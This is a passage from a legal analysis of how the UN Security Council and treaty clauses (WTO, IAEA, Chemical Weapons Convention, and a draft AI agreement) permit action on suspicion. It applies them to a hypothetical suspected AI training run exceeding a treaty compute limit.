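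Libya sued the United States and Britain at the ICJ on 3 March under a 1971 convention on attacks against aircraft, which allows a state to prosecute suspects itself instead of extraditing them. It asked for provisional measures to stop the two governments from coercing it. The hearings ended on 28 March. Three days later the Security Council adopted Resolution 748 by ten votes to none, with five abstentions. The Council found that Libya's failure to renounce terrorism by concrete actions, and in particular to respond fully to the requests, was a threat to the peace. It ordered all states to cut air links with Libya and stop selling it arms from 15 April unless Libya complied.

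On 14 April the ICJ refused Libya's request by eleven votes to five. It reasoned that both Libya and its opponents had to obey the resolution, and that under Article 103 this duty appeared to prevail over the 1971 convention. The Court no longer considered it appropriate to give provisional protection to any rights Libya had held before 31 March. It stressed that this was not a final ruling on the resolution's legal effect. In 1998 the Court held that it could hear the case, but the parties ended it in 2003 before any judgment on the merits.

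Libya surrendered the two men in April 1999, and the Council suspended the sanctions. In January 2001, almost nine years after the sanctions began, a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands convicted one of them and acquitted the other. The acquittal did not contradict the Council, because the Council had based the sanctions on Libya's refusal to cooperate and had not declared either man guilty. Basing sanctions on a refusal helps the Council act early, since it can usually establish a refusal within weeks. But it can be unfair, because a state may have a lawful reason to refuse, as Libya claimed to have.

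### Madrid: a wrong accusation within hours

The Council took no such care after bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 190 people on 11 March 2004. It adopted Resolution 1530 the same day. The United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Madrid Terrorist Bombings* (2004) records that the vote was unanimous and that the resolution called the attacks a threat to peace and security and attributed them to ETA, an armed Basque separatist group.

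Leopold (2004) reported from the United Nations that members had no way to check the accusation. Some hesitated, but all fifteen accepted the word of the Spanish government, which faced a general election three days later. The accusation was false. Islamist militants had carried out the bombings, and by 16 March investigators no longer considered ETA a prime suspect (Deen, 2004, *U.N. Loses Face Over Hurried Vote on Spain Bombing*). A later communication to the Council, in UN records, stated only that new evidence pointed to citizens of other countries. The Council never withdrew or amended the resolution.

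*Naming and Shaming* (O'Donnell, 2006) treats the episode as a case of mistaken identity and asks how easily a state can manipulate the Council. Here Spain needed only a few hours and the sympathy of the other members. The mistake did limited damage because the Council imposed no sanctions on ETA. The Council could have condemned the bombings just as strongly without naming anyone.

Council members do not always defer to an accuser. In February 2003 the United States showed the Council intercepted conversations and satellite images as evidence that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. Most members wanted UN inspectors to continue their work, and the United States and Britain dropped a draft resolution that would have cleared the way for war. They invaded Iraq anyway, and investigators later found no stockpiles. The Council was more sceptical when its decision could have led to an invasion, though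 no rule required it to be.

### Iran in 2006: an order based on missing assurances

In September 2005 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that Iran had not complied with its safeguards agreement, under which it must declare nuclear material and admit inspectors. The board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006. In March the Council's president issued a statement calling on Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs, but Iran continued.

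The Council adopted Resolution 1696 on 31 July by fourteen votes to one, with Qatar against. According to a summary by the United Nations (2006), it was seriously concerned that after more than three years the IAEA still could not provide assurances about undeclared material and activities. It gave Iran one month to suspend enrichment and invoked Article 40 to make the suspension mandatory. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1696 (2006)* (2006) sets out members' intention to adopt measures under Article 41 if Iran did not comply, and confirms that such measures would be unnecessary if it did.

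The Security Council acted on Iran because it lacked assurances about the country's nuclear programme. Nobody had proved that Iran was building a weapon, and the Council did not claim that anyone had. Its use of Chapter VII implied that there was a threat to the peace, but it did not expressly say so.

The Council also prohibited activity that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not. Iran argued that nobody could stop it from pursuing a civilian nuclear programme, and the treaty does recognise a right to peaceful nuclear energy. The Carnegie Endowment's *UN Resolution 1696 Moots Iranian Legal Claims* (2006) concluded that the resolution undermined this defence. Iran now had a separate duty to obey the Council, whatever the treaty allowed.

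The Council's order to suspend uranium enrichment came 310 days after the IAEA board's finding. Diplomacy took up most of that time, because the permanent members had to agree on a text that none would veto. Iran went on enriching uranium, and in December 2006 the Council imposed the first of several rounds of sanctions.

### How the snapback reversed the veto

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. The Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 and agreed to lift its sanctions. Western governments worried that Russia or China would veto new sanctions if Iran cheated. The resolution therefore included a mechanism, known as the snapback, for restoring the old ones:

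1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it believes amounts to significant non-performance by another participant.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a draft resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted.
3. If the draft passes, the sanctions stay lifted.
4. If it fails, whether through a veto or a lack of votes, the old sanctions return automatically.

Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this a "reverse veto". Normally a permanent member can stop the Council from imposing sanctions, but here it could stop the Council from keeping them lifted. The complaining state only had to declare a belief, and nobody had to test whether it was correct.

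The United States first tried to use the mechanism in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. It argued that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected that a state that had left could not complain, and the Council's president took no action.

Britain, France and Germany, which were still in the deal, notified the Council on 28 August 2025. They cited Iran's stock of enriched uranium, which was far above the agreed limit, and its restrictions on inspectors. *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025) reports that a draft to keep the sanctions lifted received only four votes on 19 September, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan. Nine members voted against it, including three permanent ones, but it had too few votes to pass even without a veto.

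A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which failed by the same margin. Security Council Report (2025), a research organisation that follows the Council, noted that Western members objected to a text that required no concessions from Iran in return. The 30 days ended at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September. RFE/RL's *Last-Minute Bid By Russia, China To Give Iran 6 More Months Fails* (2025) lists the restored measures, which include an arms embargo, limits on missile activity, a ban on enrichment and a freeze on assets.

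### Are the sanctions in force?

Iran, Russia and China deny that the snapback took effect. They say the sanctions ended for good when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. According to Sedehi, their main arguments include that the Europeans did not try to settle the dispute in good faith, since Iran had signed a new inspection arrangement with the IAEA on 9 September, and that the Europeans had lost the right to enforce the deal because they broke it themselves by failing to deliver the promised economic benefits.

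Their most substantial argument concerns procedure. The deal provided for a joint commission, a meeting of ministers and an advisory board to examine a complaint before it reached the Council, which could take up to 50 days. The Europeans had started this process in 2020, but Sedehi reports that the commission never met. He adds that the Europeans had earlier criticised Iran for skipping the same steps.

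Britain's ambassador replied that the resolution requires only a notification. The wording supports her reading, because the paragraph on the snapback does not mention the other steps, and elsewhere the Council merely "encourages" participants to use them. But the text of the deal is annexed to the resolution, so the opposite reading has some basis. Timing also mattered, because if the three governments had started the full procedure on 28 August, it could have lasted until 17 October, too late for the 30-day period to end before the resolution expired.

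No court has ruled on whether the UN sanctions on Iran have been restored. The UN's administrative staff treat them as restored, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*, but Russia calls that position unlawful. The Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026) reports that Iran again insisted in a letter of 2 December 2026 that resolution 2231 had lapsed.

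Under the snapback, no permanent member could veto the return of the sanctions, but members can still block their monitoring. A committee of all fifteen Council members oversees the sanctions and decides by consensus, so any member can block its decisions. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed renewing the mandate of the experts who were supposed to report violations, although eleven members supported it. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that the committee still had no chair. Britain maintains that the sanctions bind every state, but a government that ignores them now runs little risk of a UN investigation.

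The IAEA board reported Iran to the Council again on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* describes this as the first such report in twenty years. The Council met on 27 October despite Russian and Chinese opposition, because members cannot veto a procedural vote on the agenda. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) had judged it unlikely that the Council would act, since either country could veto a new measure. Both had voted for the order against Iran in 2006. The agency's concerns are at least as serious now, so the difference is due to the politics of the permanent members rather than the evidence.

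### Correcting a mistake: Kadi and the Ombudsperson

A sanction without an end date stays in force until the Council votes to lift it, so one permanent member can keep even a mistaken sanction in place by veto. For a long time individuals had no better protection than states. In October 2001 a Council committee put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with al-Qaeda. The European Union then froze his assets, as the Council required of the EU's member states. Nobody showed him the evidence or gave him a hearing.

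Kadi could not sue the Security Council, so he challenged the EU regulation that carried out its decision. On 3 September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to him. It held that the EU must respect the rights to a defence and to judicial review even when it implements a Security Council decision. The judges left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. The EU sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons for his listing, considered his reply and renewed the freeze.

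In July 2013 the Court ruled for Kadi a second time and set a standard of proof. The EU must show that at least one of its reasons for listing a person is specific enough and has a sufficiently solid factual basis, and the listed person does not have to disprove those reasons. The EU had produced no evidence for its allegations against Kadi. Governments may keep sensitive intelligence from the listed person, but the EU can rely on it only if the judges can see it.

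Critics objected that a regional court was second-guessing the Council and could leave EU states unable to obey the Council's decisions. The Court answered that it was reviewing only EU law and that the Council's own listing remained valid. That answer is legally coherent, but in practice a freeze loses much of its effect when European banks no longer apply it. The pressure also helped to change the UN's procedures.

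In 2009 the Council created an independent Ombudsperson to review requests for removal from people on the al-Qaeda list, which now also covers Islamic State. The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments, discusses the case with the listed person and assesses whether there is "a reasonable and credible basis" for the listing. This standard is lower than a criminal court's, but the Council rarely publishes any standard of proof. Since 2011 a recommendation to remove someone takes effect after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep the listing or a member sends the case to the full Council.

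The committee removed Kadi in October 2012 after such a review. He had been on the list for eleven years. The UN has no procedure for compensating people it lists by mistake, and the Ombudsperson does not help states or people on other sanctions lists.

### The example: a pause that one vote can block

State A asks the Council to order a pause in the suspected training run. A needs nine members who consider the suspicion serious enough, and no veto. It does not have to prove that the company has exceeded 10^24 FLOP. A's present evidence could persuade the members, even though it would probably not satisfy a court. A could also show secret intelligence to friendly members without giving State B a copy.

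Resolution 1696 is the closest model. The Council could use Article 40 to order B to pause the run, keep the usage logs and admit inspectors, without finding that B had broken the treaty. If the Council acted within the first 35 hours, it could stop the run before any breach. If B refused, the Council could impose sanctions for the refusal, as it did with Libya. A worldwide ban on selling chips to B would be broader than A's own embargo, but would not take effect any sooner.

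In principle, the Council could authorise a strike on the data centre, although A could not justify one as self-defence. But force would be hard to defend as necessary if a pause and inspections had not been tried first.

The order would rest on the Charter, so it would bind B even if B had never joined the AI treaty and even if no court had jurisdiction.

The veto makes much more difference. If B were the United States or China, which have the leading AI companies, it could block the order by itself, even as a party to the dispute. The Charter requires parties to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Chapter VII. If B were a close ally of the United States or China, A could probably get a meeting but not an order. The Council could therefore act most easily against a weaker state with no permanent member to protect it.

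How quickly the Council acts depends on whether the permanent members already agree. If it moved as fast as it did after the Madrid bombings, the run would still be below the limit. If it took 310 days, the time between the IAEA's finding and the Council's order to Iran, the run could reach about 214 times the limit.

A snapback could get around the veto, but the Council would have to adopt it in advance. Suppose a resolution provided that any party's complaint triggers a pause unless the Council votes within 30 days to let the work continue. The run could reach about 21 times the limit before the pause began. A 24-hour period would start the pause in time, but one mistaken or hostile complaint could then stop any large data centre, and a permanent member could keep it stopped with its veto. The United States and China would have to accept this risk for their own companies, whereas the snapback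 that the permanent members agreed to in 2015 threatened only Iran. The resolution would also need to specify whether other procedures must come first, and to give inspectors a mandate that no later veto could end.

If A's accusation was wrong but made in good faith, A would probably owe nothing, because the Council would have given the order. If the order shut down the whole building for 30 days, B's company would lose about $28.8 million in rent, and nobody would have to repay it. The Council could reduce the damage by limiting the order to training runs and giving it an end date. If the order had no end date, B would need nine votes and no veto to have it lifted, even after inspectors had cleared the company.

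## Treaty clauses that allow action on suspicion

The snapback allowed a state to bring back UN sanctions on Iran simply by complaining, because the Security Council had agreed to this in advance. Parties to a treaty can make the same kind of agreement. Under Article 55 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, special rules that states have agreed on replace the general ones. The parties can therefore choose how much evidence is enough, who judges it and what action may follow. Existing treaties on food safety, nuclear material and chemical weapons all allow some action before anyone has proof.

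### Import restrictions on insufficient evidence

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may restrict imports to protect people, animals or plants from disease, pests or contaminated food, but they normally need a scientific risk assessment first. Article 5.7 of the WTO's agreement on health measures makes an exception when the evidence is too thin for an assessment. In *Japan – Agricultural Products II* (1999), the WTO's Appellate Body held that a state must meet four conditions to use it:

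1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The state bases its measure on the pertinent information available.
3. It seeks the further information it needs for a more objective assessment.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

Japan did not meet the last two conditions. To keep out the codling moth, it made exporters test their pest treatments separately on each variety of a fruit. Almost four years after the agreement took effect, Japan had neither collected the evidence it needed nor reviewed the rule, although the evidence would have been fairly easy to collect.

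Japan lost again in 2003 over restrictions on American apples, which it feared would spread a bacterial disease called fire blight. Scientists had studied the disease for about 200 years. The Appellate Body held that Article 5.7 applies when there is too little evidence to assess a risk, not whenever some uncertainty remains.

A state that loses such a case normally has to lift the restriction but does not have to pay for past losses, so exporters bear the cost of a mistaken suspicion. In return, the restriction is provisional, and the state has to keep investigating.

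### Reporting what inspectors cannot verify

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Their inspection agreements follow a standard text from the early 1970s. Paragraph 19 of that text lets the agency's Board of Governors, a body of 35 governments, report a state to the Security Council if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, but it does not have to find that the state diverted any material.

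The Board used this power against North Korea in 1993. North Korea had declared that it separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990, but the inspectors' samples suggested several operations in different years. American satellite images also pointed to two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. Inspectors might have used that waste to work out how much plutonium the country had made.

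On 9 February the agency asked for access to both sites, and North Korea refused. The Board gave North Korea another month, during which the country announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, 51 days after the request, the Board voted by 28 to 2 to report North Korea to the Council for non-compliance and declared that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. In May the Council merely called on North Korea to cooperate. The inspectors never got the access they had asked for, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

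Under such a clause, a state gains nothing by hiding evidence. But inspectors may be unable to verify the claims of a state that has nothing left to hide. In early 2003 UN inspectors could not account for chemical and biological weapons that Iraq claimed to have destroyed in 1991. Iraq had kept poor records, and investigators later concluded that the stocks no longer existed. The consequences of a "not able to verify" finding should therefore be easy to undo. In the nuclear case they are mild, since the Board can report the state and cut off the agency's assistance but cannot close a plant.

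### Inspections that go ahead unless members object

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party request a challenge inspection of any place in another party's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three quarters of the Convention's 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the requesting state nor the suspected state may vote, so 31 other governments must vote against the inspection to block it.

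The accused state has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive at the border to let them into the site. It may also protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by covering equipment or logging off computers. Such measures do little to hinder an inspection of a chemical plant, where inspectors can take samples, but they could make an inspection of a data centre worthless.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the Convention has been in force since 1997 and the United States has repeatedly accused Russia of violating it. A government that makes a request may have to reveal its intelligence, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. If the Council finds a request abusive, it may consider making the accuser pay for the inspection. The right to inspect may still deter some violations, but nobody knows whether the timetable would work in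 practice.

### How the draft agreement handles a suspicion

The draft agreement borrows from both arms control models. Under its Article XI, a party that suspects a violation notifies the accused party, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to provide clarification. Scher and colleagues chose five days instead of the ten that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and they think even five may be too long.

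If the answer does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the draft's own Executive Council for a challenge inspection, for which Article X requires "credible information". Once the Council approves, the accused party must grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. (This would not stop anyone from sending a model out over the internet.)

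| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 41 states | United States and China at first |
| Vote | Inspection goes ahead unless three quarters object | Inspection needs consensus |
| Can the accused state vote? | No | Yes, if it sits on the Council |
| Deadline for access | 108 hours after inspectors arrive | 24 hours after the Council's decision |
| Limit on requests | None | 20 inspections a year in each party's territory |
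| Cost of an abusive request | Accuser may have to pay | No rule |

The draft agreement is therefore quicker once the Council has decided, but much easier to obstruct. The United States and China can each block inspections of their own data centres or an ally's. Both the inspected party and the party that requested the inspection must also approve the inspectors, although lists prepared in advance should shorten that step.

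Scher and colleagues give practical reasons for this arrangement: the United States and China lead the field, no agreement would work without them, and a small council can change the rules quickly. They also expect each country to rely on its own intelligence, so the draft gives both all the information that the treaty's technical staff collect. These reasons explain why the two countries might sign, but they don't help a smaller party that suspects one of them.

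Article VII contains a stronger version of the nuclear agency's "not able to verify" finding. If the technical staff conclude that they cannot be sure chips are free of prohibited uses, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. The operator's failure to make the work verifiable is enough, without proof that a prohibited training run took place. Either Council member could, however, veto the staff's decision.

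### Protective Actions

Article XII of the draft agreement goes furthest, letting any party take "Protective Actions" if there is "credible evidence" that someone is conducting prohibited activities aimed at superintelligence, or imminently intends to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate, and the acting party must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

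Article II treats unauthorised development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the acting party does not have to prove what the developer wanted to build. It does need credible evidence that the development breaks the limits, but the draft does not define "credible". The party can act without the Council's approval. The Council reviews the action afterwards and may call for sanctions if the action was unnecessary or excessive. Since the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

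Scher and colleagues defend the clause as part of the treaty's deterrent. They believe a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, so a response that waits for proof might come too late. They also expect threatened states to act whether or not a treaty allows it, and argue that an explicit clause can at least limit those states' actions. They hope the short deadlines will persuade states to wait for the Council's ruling.

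The text gives that hope little support. Article XII makes Protective Actions a last resort, to follow sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, but exempts "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A government could describe almost any large training run that way. The acting party has to limit harm to civilians only where this is practical and "subject to mission requirements". The laws of war are stricter, and a treaty between some states cannot relax them.

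Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet worm, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. These cases show that states use sabotage and force to stop weapons programmes, but not that doing so is lawful. Most lawyers who examined the 2025 strikes thought they were unlawful.

### Can a state agree in advance to an attack on itself?

A breach of a training limit is not an armed attack, so a strike under Article XII could hardly qualify as self-defence, even under the broader readings of the *Caroline* test. Its best justification is that the target consented to it by joining the treaty. Under Article 20 of the International Law Commission's articles, valid consent makes an otherwise unlawful act lawful, provided the act stays within the limits of that consent. Governments often rely on this rule when they invite foreign troops to fight rebels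 on their territory. The draft agreement would rely on it in a harder case, where a government consented years earlier but objects at the time of the strike.

Supporters of advance consent can point out that a state exercises its sovereignty when it makes binding promises, as the ICJ's predecessor held in the *Wimbledon* case of 1923. A promise that lapsed as soon as a state broke the treaty would not deter violations. States have also signed treaties of this kind. For example, African governments adopted the Constitutive Act of the African Union in 2000, and its Article 4(h) gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity.

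Article 4(h) is narrower than Article XII. The right belongs to the Union, and its Assembly of heads of state must decide by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. Lawyers disagree about whether the Union would need the Security Council's permission, which Article 53 of the UN Charter requires for enforcement action by regional organisations. The Union has never used the power. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi and threatened to invoke Article 4(h) if the government refused to admit the force. The government refused, and the Assembly decided not to send it.

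The Cyprus treaty of 1960 shows how a state can stretch the meaning of a clause that each party may apply alone. Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the island's constitution, and each reserved a right to "take action" to restore it. Turkey relied on this clause when it invaded in 1974 after a coup backed by the Greek junta. Turkish troops remain on the island, and lawyers still dispute whether "action" included force.

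Peremptory norms are the main legal obstacle to such clauses. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when the parties conclude it. A clause permitting a small strike might therefore be valid if only the ban on aggression is peremptory, but not if the whole ban on force is. Another argument is that the ban doesn't cover force used with consent, so the clause creates no conflict. This argument is stronger when a government has invited the troops than when it is asking the other side to stop.

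The same disagreement determines whether Article 103 of the Charter, which gives Charter obligations priority over other treaties, overrides Article XII. If consent takes a strike outside the Charter's ban on force, Article XII does not conflict with the Charter. Otherwise, the ban prevails and Article XII cannot authorise the strike.

The ICJ has not ruled on a clause like this. In *Armed Activities* (2005) it held that Congo could withdraw its consent to the presence of Ugandan troops without any formality, but Congo had not promised by treaty to keep them. The safer view is that a state's consent to force must still exist when another state acts on it. Parties are much freer to consent in advance to inspections, asset freezes and cyber operations short of force, because states can agree to set aside the rules that would otherwise forbid these measures.

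Technology could help a treaty avoid much of the problem. Scher and colleagues mention switches inside chip clusters that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's hardware. Finke describes a similar idea, in which the parties jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. A state that installs such a device agrees to a specific, nonviolent measure and cannot easily withdraw its consent later. But chips that can resist tampering by a capable state do not exist yet, and Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that developing them will take another two to five years. A switch that was hacked or triggered by mistake could also shut down hospitals and power companies that depend on the same chips.

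### States outside the treaty

Consent cannot justify action against a state that never gave it. Under Articles 34 and 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty can bind a state that is not a party only if that state expressly accepts the obligation in writing. A treaty rule can also bind non-parties by becoming customary law, but that usually takes years.

The parties to the draft agreement could still put a good deal of pressure on outsiders. They would refuse to sell them AI chips and the machines that make them. Such a refusal is lawful unless a trade agreement requires otherwise. An outsider may also accept the rules separately. Taiwan, for example, admits nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the IAEA and the United States, although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

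Article XII also allows Protective Actions against non-parties. It cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and asserts that superintelligence may require pre-emptive action. The parties can agree to read Article 51 that way, but they cannot change what it means for everyone else. A non-party that they bombed could treat the strike as an armed attack, and the parties' promise not to retaliate would not bind it. Scher and colleagues might answer that a treaty that leaves some states out is useless if one uncontrolled system anywhere is fatal. That is a reason to seek universal membership or a Security Council resolution, which can bind states that never joined the treaty.

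The draft agreement's withdrawal clause requires a departing state to give up its large chip clusters during the notice period and keeps it exposed to Protective Actions afterwards. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention allows a treaty to provide that some duties outlast a party's exit, so the parties have a better argument against a former member than against a state that never joined, though a weaker one than against a current member. The doubts about consent to force still apply.

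### What the United States and China had agreed by December 2026

The draft agreement depends on the United States and China, whose talks are at a much earlier stage. On 25 September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" for AI. Neither quoted passage mentions inspections, responses to a violation or limits on training.

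Shortly before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the two countries' mechanism for notifying each other of serious incidents was not yet operational. Officials were preparing to discuss how the two sides could warn each other of safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems.

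After the meeting, President Trump announced that he and President Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the written statements released after the talks did not include this. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports only that Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for keeping AI under human control.

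Other recent commitments do not fill the gap. In November the United States and nine partners, not including China, promised to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. This might help them trace chips, but it sets no limit on training. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six American companies agreed to hire outside auditors to monitor the safety of their models by the end of the year. The accord is voluntary, and the auditors will work for the companies and will not inspect anything for a foreign government.

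Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on frontier AI development can be verified and independently audited. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on past cooperation between the US and China to explore what the two countries could verify together. But as of early December, the talks had produced no published text on how either country could check the other's training runs or what it could do about a suspected violation.

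### The example: a week to open the door

Suppose the treaty between State A and State B includes both the training limit and Articles X to XII of the draft agreement. A raises its concern as soon as the training run starts, B takes the full five days it is allowed to reply, and the Council approves an inspection one day later.

| Step | Time since the run began | Size of the run |
|---|---|---|
| B acknowledges the concern | 36 hours | just over the limit |
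| B provides its clarification | 5 days | 3.5 times the limit |
| The Council approves an inspection | 6 days | 4.1 times the limit |
| B admits the inspectors | 7 days | 4.8 times the limit |

This is far quicker than any court in the earlier cases except the ICJ in *LaGrand*, but still too slow to stop the run before the 35-hour mark. If the danger begins at 10^26 FLOP, which the cluster would reach after 145 days, the inspectors would arrive with about 95% of that time left. The timetable therefore suits a limit set well below the dangerous level, as Scher and colleagues set theirs.

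A could also skip the exchange of letters and request an inspection at once. The Council would have to agree in less than eleven hours for inspectors to get inside before the run passed the limit. If the treaty instead used the chemical weapons rule, an inspection would go ahead unless three quarters of a larger council objected within 12 hours, so no single government could block it. With the same 24-hour deadline for access, the inspectors would enter after 36 hours, about an hour and a quarter too late to prevent the breach but early enough to find it in the logs. The treaty would have to require the operator to keep those logs and forbid B from logging off the computers during the visit.

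The rest of the draft agreement would help A even more, because it would require B to declare the 20,000 chips and accept continuous monitoring. If B had not declared the chips, A could rely on the shipping records alone. If B had declared them but inspectors could not tell whether they were running training or inference, the operator would have to switch them off. B would then have a strong reason to produce the logs quickly.

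A clause modelled on the WTO rule would let A halt chip sales to B on the evidence A already has, even if a trade agreement between them normally forbade this. A would have to keep looking for better evidence and review the embargo, perhaps every 30 days.

A might prefer a Protective Action. Its evidence is arguably credible, although only the defector has mentioned training. A cyber operation that briefly paused the job would be the easiest to defend, since B consented to such operations when it joined the treaty and nothing prevents a state from giving that consent. Bombing the building would still be legally very risky, because B would certainly object and A could not be confident that B's earlier consent still counted.

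The treaty would change who bears the loss if A was wrong. Under the general law of countermeasures, A must pay for an honest mistake. Under Article XII, an operation based on credible evidence could be lawful even if the chips were only running existing models, so A might owe nothing. A week's shutdown would cost B's company about $6.7 million in rent. The draft agreement has no rule on compensation, but its parties could agree that the accuser, or a common fund, pays whenever inspectors clear the accused. This would not slow the response, and it would make governments more careful about accusing others.

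If B never joined the treaty, none of these clauses would bind it, and A would have to rely on the general rules. The lack of a court would matter less than under the other doctrines, because the Council would judge the dispute. But if B were the United States or China, it would be judging its own case, and A could not expect an inspection or a ruling.
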